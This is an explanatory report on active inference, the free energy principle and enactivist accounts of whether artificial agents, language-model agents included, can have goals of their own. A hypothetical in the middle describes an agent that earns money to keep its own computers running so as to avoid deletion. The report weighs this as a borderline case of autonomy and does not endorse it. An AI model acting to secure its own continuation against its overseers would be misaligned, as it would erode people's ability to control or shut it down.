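# Artificial agents that choose their own goals: active inference, the free energy principle and their limits

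## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An artificial agent is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Engineers usually decide in advance what an agent is for and build that purpose in as a rule, a target or a score. Some researchers instead want agents whose goals come from their own condition, roughly as hunger sends an animal to look for food. Many of them work with the free energy principle, a mathematical account of systems that persist, and active inference, a closely related method for building agents.

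Two delivery robots show the contrast. One follows a single rule, which is to return to its charger when its battery falls to 20 percent. It does this even on a freezing day, when the battery drains too fast for it to arrive, and even when the last customer lives two doors away. The other robot instead estimates its charge, the temperature of its motors and how well it knows the building, and it recharges, rests or explores according to which of these most needs attention. It may carry on at 15 percent if a charger is close by, or turn back at 40 percent if the charger is far away.

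Whether the robot without the rule sets its own goals depends on what counts as setting a goal.

### Three degrees of goal choice

In the weakest sense of choosing goals, an agent chooses how to reach a fixed goal. The robot with the 20 percent rule does this when it plans a route to the charger, and so does any chess program. In a stronger sense, an agent chooses which of several fixed needs to serve now. In the strongest sense, it forms new goals or changes the ones it has. Most disputes about whether artificial agents choose their goals depend on which of these senses the speakers mean.

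Much of the current work with simulated agents studies choice among fixed needs. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulates a forager on a grid of 36 squares with one food tile and one water tile. The forager has internal levels for hunger, thirst and oxygen, and it dies if any of them crosses its limit. The hunger and thirst levels drop by one at every step. Drinking restores a third of the thirst range but puts the forager under water, where oxygen drops by two levels per step. On land, oxygen recovers by only one level per step. No fixed ranking of the needs works, because even a thirsty forager should stay out of the water a little longer if it is short of oxygen. It also has to estimate how depleted it is from noisy signals. The forager faces a real and difficult choice, but the designers picked the three needs and their limits, and nothing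 it learns could add or remove a need.

Living things seem to generate new goals as well as pursue the ones they have. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes organisms this way and argues that they need new goals because evolution could not build in goals for dangers that did not yet exist, such as driving too fast. Evolution could instead produce a general way of learning that creates and refines goals as new situations arise.

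However, the border between new means and new ends is not sharp. In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, Kelkar (2021) proposed an agent that starts with a small set of internal variables to keep within limits and then learns further ones, much as a person acquires habits, resolutions and career plans. If each learned variable matters only because it helps with the starting set, the learned variables look more like elaborate means than new ends. The case for calling one of them an end would be much stronger if it kept steering the agent after it had stopped helping. Kelkar outlined the agent but did not present a working version, so there is no behaviour to inspect.

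The three degrees also do not settle whether an agent's ends are its own. An animal never chose to need oxygen, yet nobody concludes that the need belongs to someone else, so owning an end does not require choosing it. People who look at very similar machines disagree about ownership, and they could still disagree even if they agreed on all of the code. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, discuss a robot with one input labelled hunger and another labelled thirst, and hold that any talk of its desire to drink is at best a metaphor. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) presents an agent with three competing needs and describes its wrong inferences about those needs as registering in distressing feelings.

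### Needs, essential variables and rewards

In this report, a need is a condition an agent must keep satisfied to continue existing or working. A goal is a state of the world, or of the agent, that the agent selects its actions to bring about. The robot always needs charge, but reaching the charger is its goal only on some afternoons.

An agent's needs can be measured using what the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, writing around 1950, called essential variables, which are quantities that must stay within limits for the agent to survive. Systolic blood pressure is an essential variable because a man soon dies if it falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas his hair can be cut from four inches to one without consequence. The species determines which variables are essential and what their limits are. Ashby called behaviour adaptive when it keeps those variables within their limits.

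Ashby also built a machine, the homeostat, to show how a system might find such behaviour without instructions. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet controlled an electric current to the other three units, so every magnet affected all the others. With some wirings, the magnets settled at the centre and returned there after a nudge, but with others they swung away. When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees, a relay advanced a stepping switch, which replaced some of the unit's connections with others whose strengths Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches kept advancing until the machine reached a stable wiring. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 possible combinations. Ashby could reverse a connection by hand, or tie two magnets together with a glass fibre, and the homeostat would reach a new stable arrangement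 by trial and error.

Ashby's machine rewires itself after damage, which is impressive even now, but on the scale above it chooses only its means. Ashby set both the goal of keeping the magnets near the centre and the limit of 45 degrees, and the machine did not change either.

Most learning agents today get their goals in the form of reward. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a function that returns a number after each step, and the agent learns by trial and error to behave in ways that make the total large over time. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) distinguishes whether an agent can judge how well it is doing from whether the standard it judges by is its own. A program that learns from labelled examples meets neither condition, since people supply the labels and judge the results. A thermostat-like controller tracks how far it is from its target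 at each moment, but someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learner can go further and assess a whole course of action by its effects, including delayed ones, but its standard is still the reward function that the designer wrote.

Kelkar objects that such rewards are arbitrary and would ground an agent's goals in its internal variables instead. This changes less than it may appear to, because the designer still has to choose the limits on those variables, just as they would choose the rewards. An agent can also have both needs and a reward function. Grimbly and colleagues mention a version of reinforcement learning that defines reward as a reduction in bodily deficit. The difference would matter more if a machine had needs that followed from what it is, as an animal's do, but it is not obvious what those would be. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance for an artificial agent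 means maintaining its battery, its hardware or the competence it has learned, and they leave the question open.

### Models, beliefs and surprisal

Later mathematics replaces Ashby's all-or-nothing limits with probabilities. It starts from the fact that an agent can rarely observe directly what matters. For example, a robot must infer its battery's charge, which is a hidden state, from the voltage it reads, which is an observation.

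A generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states cause observations and how actions change states. In its simplest form it has two parts. The prior gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation comes in, and the likelihood gives the probability of each observation if a certain state holds. Bayes' rule combines them. With s for the state and o for the observation:

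p(s | o) = p(o | s) × p(s) / p(o)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the state given the observation. When researchers write that an agent "believes" something, they mean that it holds probabilities like these, without claiming anything about whether it has experiences.

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, works through a medical case in which intuition is badly wrong. A disease affects 1 percent of people. A test detects it in 95 percent of those who have it, and gives a false positive in 15 percent of those who do not. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 95 of them test positive. But 1,485 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 95 in 1,580 chance of having the disease, or about 6 percent. This posterior probability is low despite the high likelihood (95 percent) because the prior (1 percent)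 is so low.

The bottom of the fraction, p(o), is the probability that the whole model gives to the observation, whatever the hidden state may be. Surprisal is its negative logarithm:

surprisal = −ln p(o)

Surprisal is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, one with probability 0.01 has 4.6, and one that is certain has zero. Surprisal is unrelated to the feeling of surprise, and it depends on the model as well as the event. In the medical example, a positive test has a probability of 0.158 and a surprisal of 1.85 nats. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the disease, the same result has a probability of 0.55 and a surprisal of 0.60 nats.

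An organism can survive in only a few of the conditions that physics allows. If it survives for long, it will usually be found in those conditions, so a model that describes it well gives them high probability. Under such a model of a human being, a body temperature of 37 degrees has very low surprisal, while one of 30 degrees has very high surprisal. Keeping surprisal low over the long run is therefore much the same as keeping the essential variables within their limits.

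Active inference lets some of the probabilities in the agent's model stand for what the agent seeks, so that it acts to make those observations come about. This step is important but unusual, because forecasts and wishes are ordinarily separate. A high probability of rain tomorrow is no reason to want rain. But if a robot's model assigns a high probability to having a full battery, an empty battery is a discrepancy that the robot will act to remove. If the model assigned a high probability to an empty battery instead, the same mechanism would lead the robot to drain it.

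An agent also has to compare things it might do. A policy is a sequence of actions, or a rule for selecting them, that the agent can evaluate before acting. The forager on its 36 squares considers every policy three steps long. It cannot compute the surprisal of observations it has not yet made, so it scores each policy by its expected free energy and favours policies with low scores. To do one thing at a time, the agent has to combine its competing needs, and it does so in this score. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* points out that a model can produce a single score and still represent each need separately, so that plenty of food does not make up for a lack of air.

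### The principle and the method

The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced the free energy principle in the mid-2000s as an account of how brains process information, and he and others have since extended it to any system that keeps its structure over time. According to the principle, systems that persist can be described as minimising variational free energy, a computable quantity that is never lower than surprisal. De Vries writes that, under suitable assumptions, such systems behave as if they minimise free energy. The principle does not require anything inside them to calculate it.

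Many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) explains that the principle instead starts from the assumption that things exist and derives what they must do, using a definition of a thing and some results from statistical physics. The paper adds that experiments cannot refute the principle, because it is mathematics, though one can still ask whether a given class of real systems meets its assumptions. It compares the principle to that of least action in mechanics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball but lets a physicist calculate the path of a particular throw.

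Active inference, the counterpart of that calculation, is a method of modelling or building agents in which perception, learning and action all minimise free energy. To use it, a researcher must commit to a specific generative model, with its states, observations and preferences. Friston and colleagues say that this produces a theory that can turn out false. The agent can also fail. For example, the baseline version of the forager lasted on average about 67 of a possible 120 steps.

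People often confuse the free energy principle with the design of particular agents built using it. A forager's survival is evidence for its design but tells us very little about the principle. The principle is also far too general to show that any particular agent is autonomous. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), who are sympathetic to the principle, point out in *The Problem of Meaning* that it applies to swinging pendulums and to the Watt governor, the spinning weights that regulate the speed of a steam engine. A pendulum has no goals of its own, so fitting the principle cannot be what gives an agent its own goals.

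The demand for such agents came largely from elsewhere. In 2009 Froese and Ziemke argued that robots with bodies, sensors and feedback still pursued their designers' goals. They proposed building artificial agents on biological principles, starting with how an organism produces and maintains itself, and asked what kind of body an agent would need for its goals to be its own. In 2022 Kiverstein and colleagues brought the two lines of work together. They wanted agents that are "the source of their own values, needs and goals" and argued that active inference could supply the formal tools, but granted that some of the models their case depends on had yet to be built. In 2026 Rafiee and Sutton judged that full autonomy of this kind had still not been achieved, and counted active inference among the approaches that move towards it.

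The remaining questions are whether this mathematics can describe an agent with goals of its own, and whether anyone could build such an agent and still direct it. If the mathematics can describe one, the second question would be harder, because the more of its goals an agent forms for itself, the fewer its builders can set in advance.

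## What makes a goal an agent's own

If an agent can own a need that it never chose, something other than choice must make that need its own. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what that is. By one standard, a bacterium has goals of its own and a robot with ten years of experience does not, while another standard excludes the bacterium but might include the robot.

### Other people's goals

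The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi proposed an influential test in the mid-1990s, while working on how software agents should interact. It distinguishes autonomy over means from autonomy over goals. An agent with only autonomy over means decides how to carry out whatever task it receives. An agent with autonomy over goals has some goals that do not derive from anyone else's will, and it adopts another agent's goal only when that serves one of its own. For example, a plumber who agrees to fix a tap adopts her customer's goal to earn the fee and will stop if the customer refuses to pay, whereas a dishwasher cannot make its work conditional on getting something in return.

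The test works well for plumbers, but for machines it leaves open whether the basic goal is the agent's own. A programmer could write an agent whose one basic goal is to increase a bank balance, and which bargains over every request. It would adopt other people's goals only to serve its own. But its own goal would be a line of the programmer's code, and the two sides dispute whether that line counts as someone else's will.

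Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, instead count an agent's action as authentic, and so as its own, if it stems from what that individual has experienced and learned. They write that it can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. They chose this standard so that an agent need not be alive or conscious, which leaves room for machines. The standard excludes single-celled organisms, whose reactions to light seem to depend on their species rather than on anything the individual has learned.

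A history of this kind can explain why two agents of the same design end up pursuing different things, but not why anything matters to either of them. A chess program that learns from its own games may develop a unique style, but it still has nothing at stake in winning. The enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that traces the mind back to the way living things keep themselves alive, starts from what an agent has at stake.

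### Systems that keep themselves going

Enactivists define autonomy by two properties, operational closure and precariousness. A system is operationally closed when each of its processes enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. In a cell, enzymes build the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane stops the enzymes from drifting apart. An operationally closed system can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and gets rid of waste. A system is precarious when its processes would break down without one another's support. Kiverstein and colleagues call a system autonomous when it has both properties. A diamond is not autonomous in this sense because, although it lasts far longer than a cell, nothing it does keeps it in existence. This sense is much narrower than the one engineers use when they call a self-driving car autonomous.

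How much this definition rules out is debatable. In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) compares a cell with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which holds the grid at 400 kilovolts. When demand jumps, the centre can signal a power station in Snowdonia to release water from a mountain reservoir. The centre runs on electricity too, so if it failed for longer than its backup generators could last, it would shut down. Its continued operation therefore depends on its own activity. However, its transistors and copper wires would survive the blackout and work again once the power returned, whereas a starved cell's enzymes and membrane break down permanently.

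Nave compares the control centre to the water cycle, which is also a loop of interdependent processes but which nobody now thinks has goals. She therefore rejects closure among precarious processes as a definition of autonomy and prefers a definition from theoretical biology, closure among constraints. A constraint is a structure, such as a membrane, that channels a flow of energy or matter. Closure occurs when the flow rebuilds the structures that channel it. This definition is stricter because the system's physical parts, and not only its activity, must depend on what the system does.

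Autonomy in either version is all or nothing, because the network either holds together or does not. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo added a further condition, adaptivity, under which things can go better or worse for a system that is still intact. Kiverstein and colleagues quote his definition, which applies when a system comes close enough to the boundary of viability, the limits beyond which it breaks down. An adaptive system can, in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and act on the difference. It reverses or at least weakens a dangerous tendency, so that its states are no longer moving outwards if they reach the boundary.

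An adaptive system that is close to a boundary and moving toward it acts to stop or reverse that movement before it reaches the boundary. Suppose that a motor burns out at 90 degrees. If it is at 84 degrees and warming by 2 degrees a minute, it has three minutes left, but if it is cooling, it is safe. An adaptive machine treats these two cases differently, even though the temperature is the same. Ashby's homeostat was not adaptive in this sense, because its relay acted only after a magnet had swung to its limit.

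In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, built these ideas into a definition of agency. Existing definitions, from robotics to philosophy, had roughly this in common: an agent is a system that does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They turned the parts of that description into three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity.
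- Interactional asymmetry: the system is itself the source of changes in how it deals with its environment.
- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms, which come from what it needs in order to stay viable.

"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) defines an agent as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps to sustain itself by doing so. The paper states that such an organisation need not be alive.

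In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use a hospital patient to show why agency requires asymmetry, meaning that the agent must be the source of its actions. A nurse's care serves the patient's norms because it keeps him alive, but he is not the source of that care, so it is not his action. Critics of the free energy principle doubt that its mathematics can represent this asymmetry.

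### Does precariousness create norms?

Most of this account depends on the claim that a system which maintains itself thereby has norms of its own. Kiverstein and colleagues defend that claim, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous system exists only as long as its processes keep one another going.
2. Some exchanges with its surroundings help those processes to continue, and others disrupt them.
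3. So some things help the system to go on existing and others threaten it, whatever any observer thinks.
4. What helps such a system to go on existing is good for it, and what threatens its existence is bad for it.
5. Therefore the system has norms that no designer or observer gave it.
6. An adaptive system is sensitive to these differences and acts on them.
7. Therefore it meets its surroundings as already good or bad for it, and does not have to work out separately what is relevant.

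The first three steps are hard to deny for a cell, but the fourth is more open to challenge. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and draws in the air it needs, so a draught threatens its existence whether or not anyone is watching. Yet few people would say that the draught is bad for the flame in any interesting sense. It simply makes the flame stop, and a critic could say the same of a poison that kills a bacterium.

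Enactivists can answer that a flame has no adaptivity, since it does nothing to counter the draught. But adaptivity enters the argument at step 6, after the norms are already supposed to exist. Either the flame has norms that it cannot follow, or a system needs adaptivity to have norms at all. The second option is more plausible, and it fits the 2009 definition, which includes adaptive regulation from the start.

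The resulting norms are minimal. They set a standard that the system's own activity can fail to meet, and a system that fails to meet it ceases to exist. They imply nothing about morality or experience, but they do distinguish a goal from a state in which a system merely settles. A pendulum can stay in equilibrium indefinitely, whereas a cell in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. This distinction is central to Barandiaran's account in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025).

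Step 7 is meant to solve the relevance problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence about how an agent can tell which of the facts it knows matter now. Suppose a delivery robot knows a million facts about its building. The colour of the carpets almost never matters, but it does when a customer asks for the parcel to go by the door with the red carpet. The robot cannot discard any fact in advance, because any of them might matter later, and checking them all before each move would take far too long. Kiverstein and colleagues think organisms escape this problem because they perceive their surroundings in terms of their needs, and because a long history of dealing with those surroundings has shaped what they notice.

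This solves only part of the problem. Needs determine what a fact has to be relevant to, but they do not identify the relevant facts. A hungry woman knows she wants food, but being hungry does not help her realize that a public holiday matters if the shops close early. She may think of it if she has found the shop shut on a holiday before, so experience helps in familiar situations, but the robot struggled mostly with unfamiliar ones. Bacteria avoid the problem largely because they have so little information to sort through.

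### Habits in place of metabolism

Engineers have found it very hard to build a machine that produces its own body as a cell does, so Di Paolo suggested looking for self-maintenance in a robot's behaviour instead. Patterns of sensing and moving might sustain themselves much as a cell's chemistry does, and the robot's goals could then come from keeping those patterns going. Enactivists call this sensorimotor autonomy.

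Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, used a model without reward to simulate a robot with habits of this sort. They compare its controller to grass that people walk across. People prefer the worn path, and by using it they keep it worn. The controller stores thousands of records, each holding a combination of sensor and motor readings, the direction in which those readings were changing, and a weight that helps determine the record's influence. When the robot returns to a similar combination, the records push its motors to do what they did before, and the repetition strengthens the records. Records that the robot stops revisiting fade.

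In one experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran filled the controller with 5,000 random records. In each trial, they placed the robot at a random spot in an arena with a light and let it run for 100 units of time. Its movements settled into repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one, the robot went around the light in a square with rounded corners. Robots that started with different random records sometimes developed habits of staying away from the light. Some habits also ended themselves. For example, one robot turned in tight loops, each a little closer to the light, until it reached a region where other records controlled its movement.

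These habits fit the definition of a closed and precarious system well. The records produce the movement, and the movement maintains the records. If a fence kept the robot from circling the light, the records would fade and the habit would disappear. The robot's body and surroundings are also part of the loop. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) compares a robot that sees with one that hears and reports that habits formed with the same sense resemble each other more than habits formed with different senses.

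The square around the light resulted from Egbert and Barandiaran's rule that repetition strengthens a pattern, together with the random records and the robot's surroundings; nobody chose it directly. This is closer to forming a new end than anything the forager can do with its three fixed needs, but it is still some way short of having a goal. To be adaptive, a habit would have to respond to threats to its own survival, which Egbert and Barandiaran had not yet studied in detail. They also leave open whether a single habit is enough for autonomy or a network of habits is needed.

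Smoking is a hard case for the idea that habits supply an agent's norms. Each cigarette makes the next one more likely, and the pattern can last for decades while it damages the smoker's lungs. If self-sustaining patterns create norms, the smoker has two conflicting sets of them, because lighting up satisfies the habit's norms but violates the body's.

Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit can harm what they call its "host". A tapeworm also sustains itself inside a host, and what is good for the tapeworm is not good for the person. Similarly, the fact that a habit such as smoking sustains itself shows at most what is good for the habit. Something else has to make the habit's norms the smoker's own.

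Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits, in which each goal is one of many interests and plans that together make up an identity. A habit would then belong to a person to the extent that it fits the rest. This works well for a smoker who is desperate to quit, because her habit clashes with most of what she cares about. But it also implies that smoking is thoroughly a contented smoker's own habit if his friendships, breaks at work and picture of himself all support it, even though it may kill him.

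That verdict seems right, because people have goals that are both their own and bad for them. A smoker also keeps smoking long after it has stopped serving any need he had before he started, which is good evidence that smoking has become an end rather than a means. But a theorist who accepts this can no longer say that an agent's own goals are the ones that keep it alive. If the theorist says instead that the body's needs override the habit, metabolism is again the source of norms, and a robot that has only habits would have none.

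### A thermostat, a bacterium, a robot and a language model

A thermostat's target of 20 degrees is clearly the householder's goal, not its own. The thermostat affects its surroundings by switching the boiler on and off, but it doesn't build or repair itself, and it isn't damaged if the house freezes.

The bacterium is the standard example of a system that meets all three conditions. As Barandiaran and Almendros describe it, its metabolism produces both its working parts and the membrane around them. This makes some chemicals nutrients for it and others poisons, and it swims towards higher concentrations of sugar. It also responds to a trend, as adaptivity requires, by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. The example is slightly imperfect, though, because the biologist Julius Adler reported in 1969 that mutants of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that cannot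 use the sugar galactose as food still swim towards it. They respond to a chemical that usually signals food, not to whether it benefits them.

The delivery robot that decides for itself when to recharge is a harder case. It turns back early if the charger is far away, which looks like adaptivity. But if its battery goes flat, its body stays intact, and it will work again when somebody charges it. Like Nave's control centre, it risks its activity but not its existence. An engineer could make the robot's memory erase itself when the power fails, so that everything it had learned would depend on its staying charged. Even then, charging would not rebuild the robot's body, and a backup copy of the memory would remove the danger of losing what it had learned.

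A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, a memory and instructions to plan. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that it fails on individuality, because people maintain the hardware and the hardware works in the same way whatever runs on it. They find it difficult to say which part of this system would be the agent. They also argue that it fails on normativity, because its standards come from an error measure that its developers chose, and nothing it does puts it at risk. As evidence, they say that such models do not notice their own mistakes until someone asks. This evidence is weaker now that reasoning models check their work as they go, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because the standards they check against still come from their training and instructions.

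Barandiaran and Almendros judge agents more favorably on interactional asymmetry. A bare language model only answers prompts, but an agent reads what it wrote earlier and so sets up many of its next steps itself. The longer these agents work without a person stepping in, the better they meet this condition, but they come no closer to meeting the other two.

An agent might get closer if it sold its work and paid for its own computers, under a contract that let the hosting company delete it after a missed payment. Its work would bring in the money to keep the computers running, and the computers would do the work. This loop is closed and precarious, so the agent would have a good claim to autonomy under the looser definition. Under Nave's definition it would be a borderline case at best, because deletion would destroy the software but leave the chips intact.

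In 2024, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also concluded that language models were not yet agents, but they saw a much smaller obstacle. Because they care about an individual's history rather than its metabolism, they thought combining existing designs might be enough.

### Designers and evolution

The philosopher Nicholas Shea also distinguishes organisms from current AI systems. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that both organisms and AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But AI agents act for purposes that others have imposed on them, while organisms have purposes of their own. He holds that purposes in nature arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and that current AI systems have nothing equivalent.

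He adds that this is true even of AI systems that start to pursue goals their makers did not want. People often take unintended behaviour as a sign that a machine has developed a will of its own. But a satnav with a faulty map also takes drivers to places nobody chose, and reaching those places is no more the satnav's own goal than reaching the correct ones was.

Having goals that fit together well does not make them an agent's own either. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents need stable ways of trading one goal off against another. Someone who holds back at a buffet to keep his friends' respect defeats his own purpose if he gorges five minutes later. An AI agent could be perfectly consistent in this way even if all its goals came from outside.

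Shea does not think that only living things could have purposes of their own. He sees tiny hints that AI systems could move in that direction, but he would like people to recognise that they can develop AI as a tool instead. Soto thinks it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency of their own. Organisms come from a long line of ancestors, have to find food and avoid being eaten, and make their own chemical parts. On this view, a machine's apparent agency reflects the agency of the people who made it.

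One objection to this distinction is that natural selection gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar, much as an engineer gave the thermostat its target. If the thermostat's goal comes from outside, the bacterium's seems to as well.

The lack of a designer cannot be what makes a goal an agent's own. It is true that natural selection does not want anything, so it had no purpose to impose, unlike the householder who wants the room to be at 20 degrees. But a thermostat that fell together by accident would have no goals either, even though nobody designed it. And if a biologist assembled a bacterium from scratch to make insulin, it would still need food as much as any wild one.

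A better reply distinguishes the origin of a norm from what keeps it in force now. A thermostat setting of 20 degrees is better than 10 only as long as somebody prefers it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because its membrane and enzymes will fall apart without energy, and this would be true whatever had produced the bacterium. Evolution explains how the bacterium came to have this need, but the need doesn't depend on anyone's wishes.

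This reply does not cover every goal that animals have. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Spawning is clearly the salmon's own goal, but it does nothing to keep the salmon alive. The salmon's ancestry explains this goal much better than its present need to maintain itself does.

The reply also implies that a designed machine can have its own goals, which agrees with Shea and the 2009 definition but contradicts Soto. If engineers built a machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts, their choice of materials would determine most of what was good for it. Those needs would still be the machine's own, just as the need for food would be the insulin-making bacterium's own.

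## How active inference turns beliefs and preferences into action

A need changes nothing in an agent's behaviour until something converts it into a choice between actions. An active inference agent does this in a cycle. Imagine a forager that moves between patches of bushes, some of which hold food. At each time step:

1. It receives an observation, such as a smell of food.
2. It updates its beliefs about the hidden states behind that observation, such as whether the patch is rich or poor.
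3. For each policy it is considering, it predicts which states and observations would follow.
4. It scores each policy by how well those predictions match its preferences and by how much it would learn.
5. It turns the scores into probabilities and acts on them.
6. It adjusts its model to fit what happened, though some agents do this only at intervals.

Step 2 minimises variational free energy, and step 4 uses expected free energy. The two have similar names and formulas, but researchers disagree about whether expected free energy follows from variational free energy.

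### Updating beliefs after an observation

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer to step 2, but it needs p(o), the total probability of the observation, which is a sum over every possible hidden state. This is easy if a patch can only be rich or poor. A robot that keeps track of 30 things, each of which can be on or off, would have to add up more than a billion terms. The agent therefore works with approximate beliefs, q(s), and adjusts them to make the variational free energy as small as possible:

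F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

E_q is the average over the hidden states, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. The term p(o, s) is the likelihood times the prior, which the agent can calculate one state at a time. If the agent also treats some of the hidden states as independent, it can find the average without going through every combination of states.

Suppose that a patch is equally likely to be rich or poor, and that it smells of food with probability 0.8 if it is rich and 0.2 if it is poor. The agent smells food. The joint probability of the smell and a rich patch is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and that of the smell and a poor patch is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the agent ignores the smell and keeps its beliefs at 50/50, then:

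F = 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.4) + 0.5 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.1) = 0.916

If it moves to the exact posterior, which is 80/20, then:

F = 0.8 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.4) + 0.2 × (ln 0.2 − ln 0.1) = 0.693

Becoming completely certain that the patch is rich also gives 0.916, so in this case overreacting to the smell is exactly as bad as ignoring it.

The lower figure, 0.693, is also the surprisal of the smell, which had a probability of 0.5. No beliefs could bring F below it. To see why, split p(o, s) into p(s | o) × p(o), which turns the formula into:

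F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprisal. Free energy is therefore surprisal plus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. For the agent that ignored the smell, this penalty is 0.223.

Better beliefs can remove the penalty but cannot change the surprisal, because the observation has already happened. An agent that wants less surprising observations has to act to obtain them.

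### Scoring what has not happened yet

To compare policies, the agent needs a distribution that gives high probability to the observations it seeks. These are its prior preferences, p*(o), which a designer usually supplies. For each policy π, it also predicts the observations it would get, q(o | π). Expected free energy combines the two:

G(π) = D_KL[q(o | π) ‖ p*(o)] + E_q[H[p(o | s)]]

The first term is risk, the distance between what the agent expects and what it prefers. The second is ambiguity, which is how unsure the agent would still be about its observations if it knew the hidden state. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compare avoiding ambiguity to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see clearly there. The comparison is apt, and it also shows a drawback,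 since the agent may favor places where it can see clearly when what it wants is somewhere else.

The same quantity can be rearranged as:

G(π) = −(instrumental value + epistemic value)

An agent that minimises G seeks both instrumental and epistemic value. Instrumental value is the average of ln p*(o) over the predicted observations, so it is high when the agent expects to see what it prefers. Epistemic value is the expected information gain, or how far the agent expects the observations to shift its beliefs about the hidden states.

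Suppose the forager can visit one of two patches. Patch A feeds it only if a hidden state holds, which it does half the time. Patch B feeds it on 80 percent of visits and reveals nothing. The table gives the rounded scores, in nats, for two strengths of preference.

| Preferred probability of "fed" | Patch | Risk | Ambiguity | Instrumental value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
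| 0.9 | A | 0.511 | 0 | −1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.9 | B | 0.044 | 0.500 | −0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| 0.99 | A | 1.614 | 0 | −2.308 | 0.693 | 1.614 |
| 0.99 | B | 0.429 | 0.500 | −0.929 | 0 | 0.929 |

With a preferred probability of 0.9, the agent takes the informative gamble at A, even though B is much more likely to feed it. With 0.99, it goes to B. The expected information gain at A is 0.693 nats in both cases, but the stronger preference increases the penalty for going hungry. The agent switches from A to B at a preferred probability of about 0.91. The preferred probability therefore also determines how readily the agent risks going hungry to gain information, and a small change in it can reverse the agent's behaviour.

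The score does not depend on whether the information will be useful. If the hidden state stays fixed, an agent that tries A first and then stays with the better patch gets 0.9n − 0.4 meals on average over n visits. An agent that always goes to B gets 0.8n. Trying A first therefore yields more meals on average only if the agent will make more than four visits. But an agent that scores one visit at a time gives A the same 0.511 whether it has one visit left or a hundred.

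The two forms of G are equal when the preferences are over observations, as they are here. Some agents have preferences over hidden states instead. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) proves that, for these agents, risk plus ambiguity is only an upper bound on the paper's starting definition of G. Two agents that nominally use the same score can therefore rank policies differently.

### From scores to actions

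The agent next converts the scores into a probability for each policy:

q(π) ∝ exp(−G(π) − F(π))

F appears here because the agent may already be partway through a policy. A policy has a low F if it explains the observations so far. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) explains that F and G have different roles, so including both does not count free energy twice. G supplies a prior belief about which policies the agent will follow, and F updates that belief with evidence.

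If the forager has no history to take into account, F has no effect and the probabilities depend only on G. With a preferred probability of 0.9, the formula gives A a probability of 51 percent. With 0.99, it gives B a probability of 66 percent. In the first case, an agent that always takes the most probable option would choose A every time, while one that samples from the probabilities would choose A only slightly more often than B.

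When policies are more than one action long, the agent also needs a rule for choosing its next action from their probabilities. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025), the agent adds up the probabilities of all the policies with the same next action and takes the action with the highest total. If the most probable policy has a probability of 0.4 and starts with a left turn, while two others have 0.35 and 0.25 and start with a right turn, the agent turns right because those two add up to 0.6.

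### Learning, and wanting to learn

So far the agent has known how its world works and has been unsure only about its current state. A more realistic agent also has to learn how often rich patches smell of food and what its actions do. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) shows that an agent that stores this knowledge as counts can learn by adding to each count the expected number of times that event happened. For example, if the agent smells food and concludes that the patch is rich with probability 0.8, it adds 0.8 to its count of rich patches that smell and 0.2 to its count of poor patches that smell.

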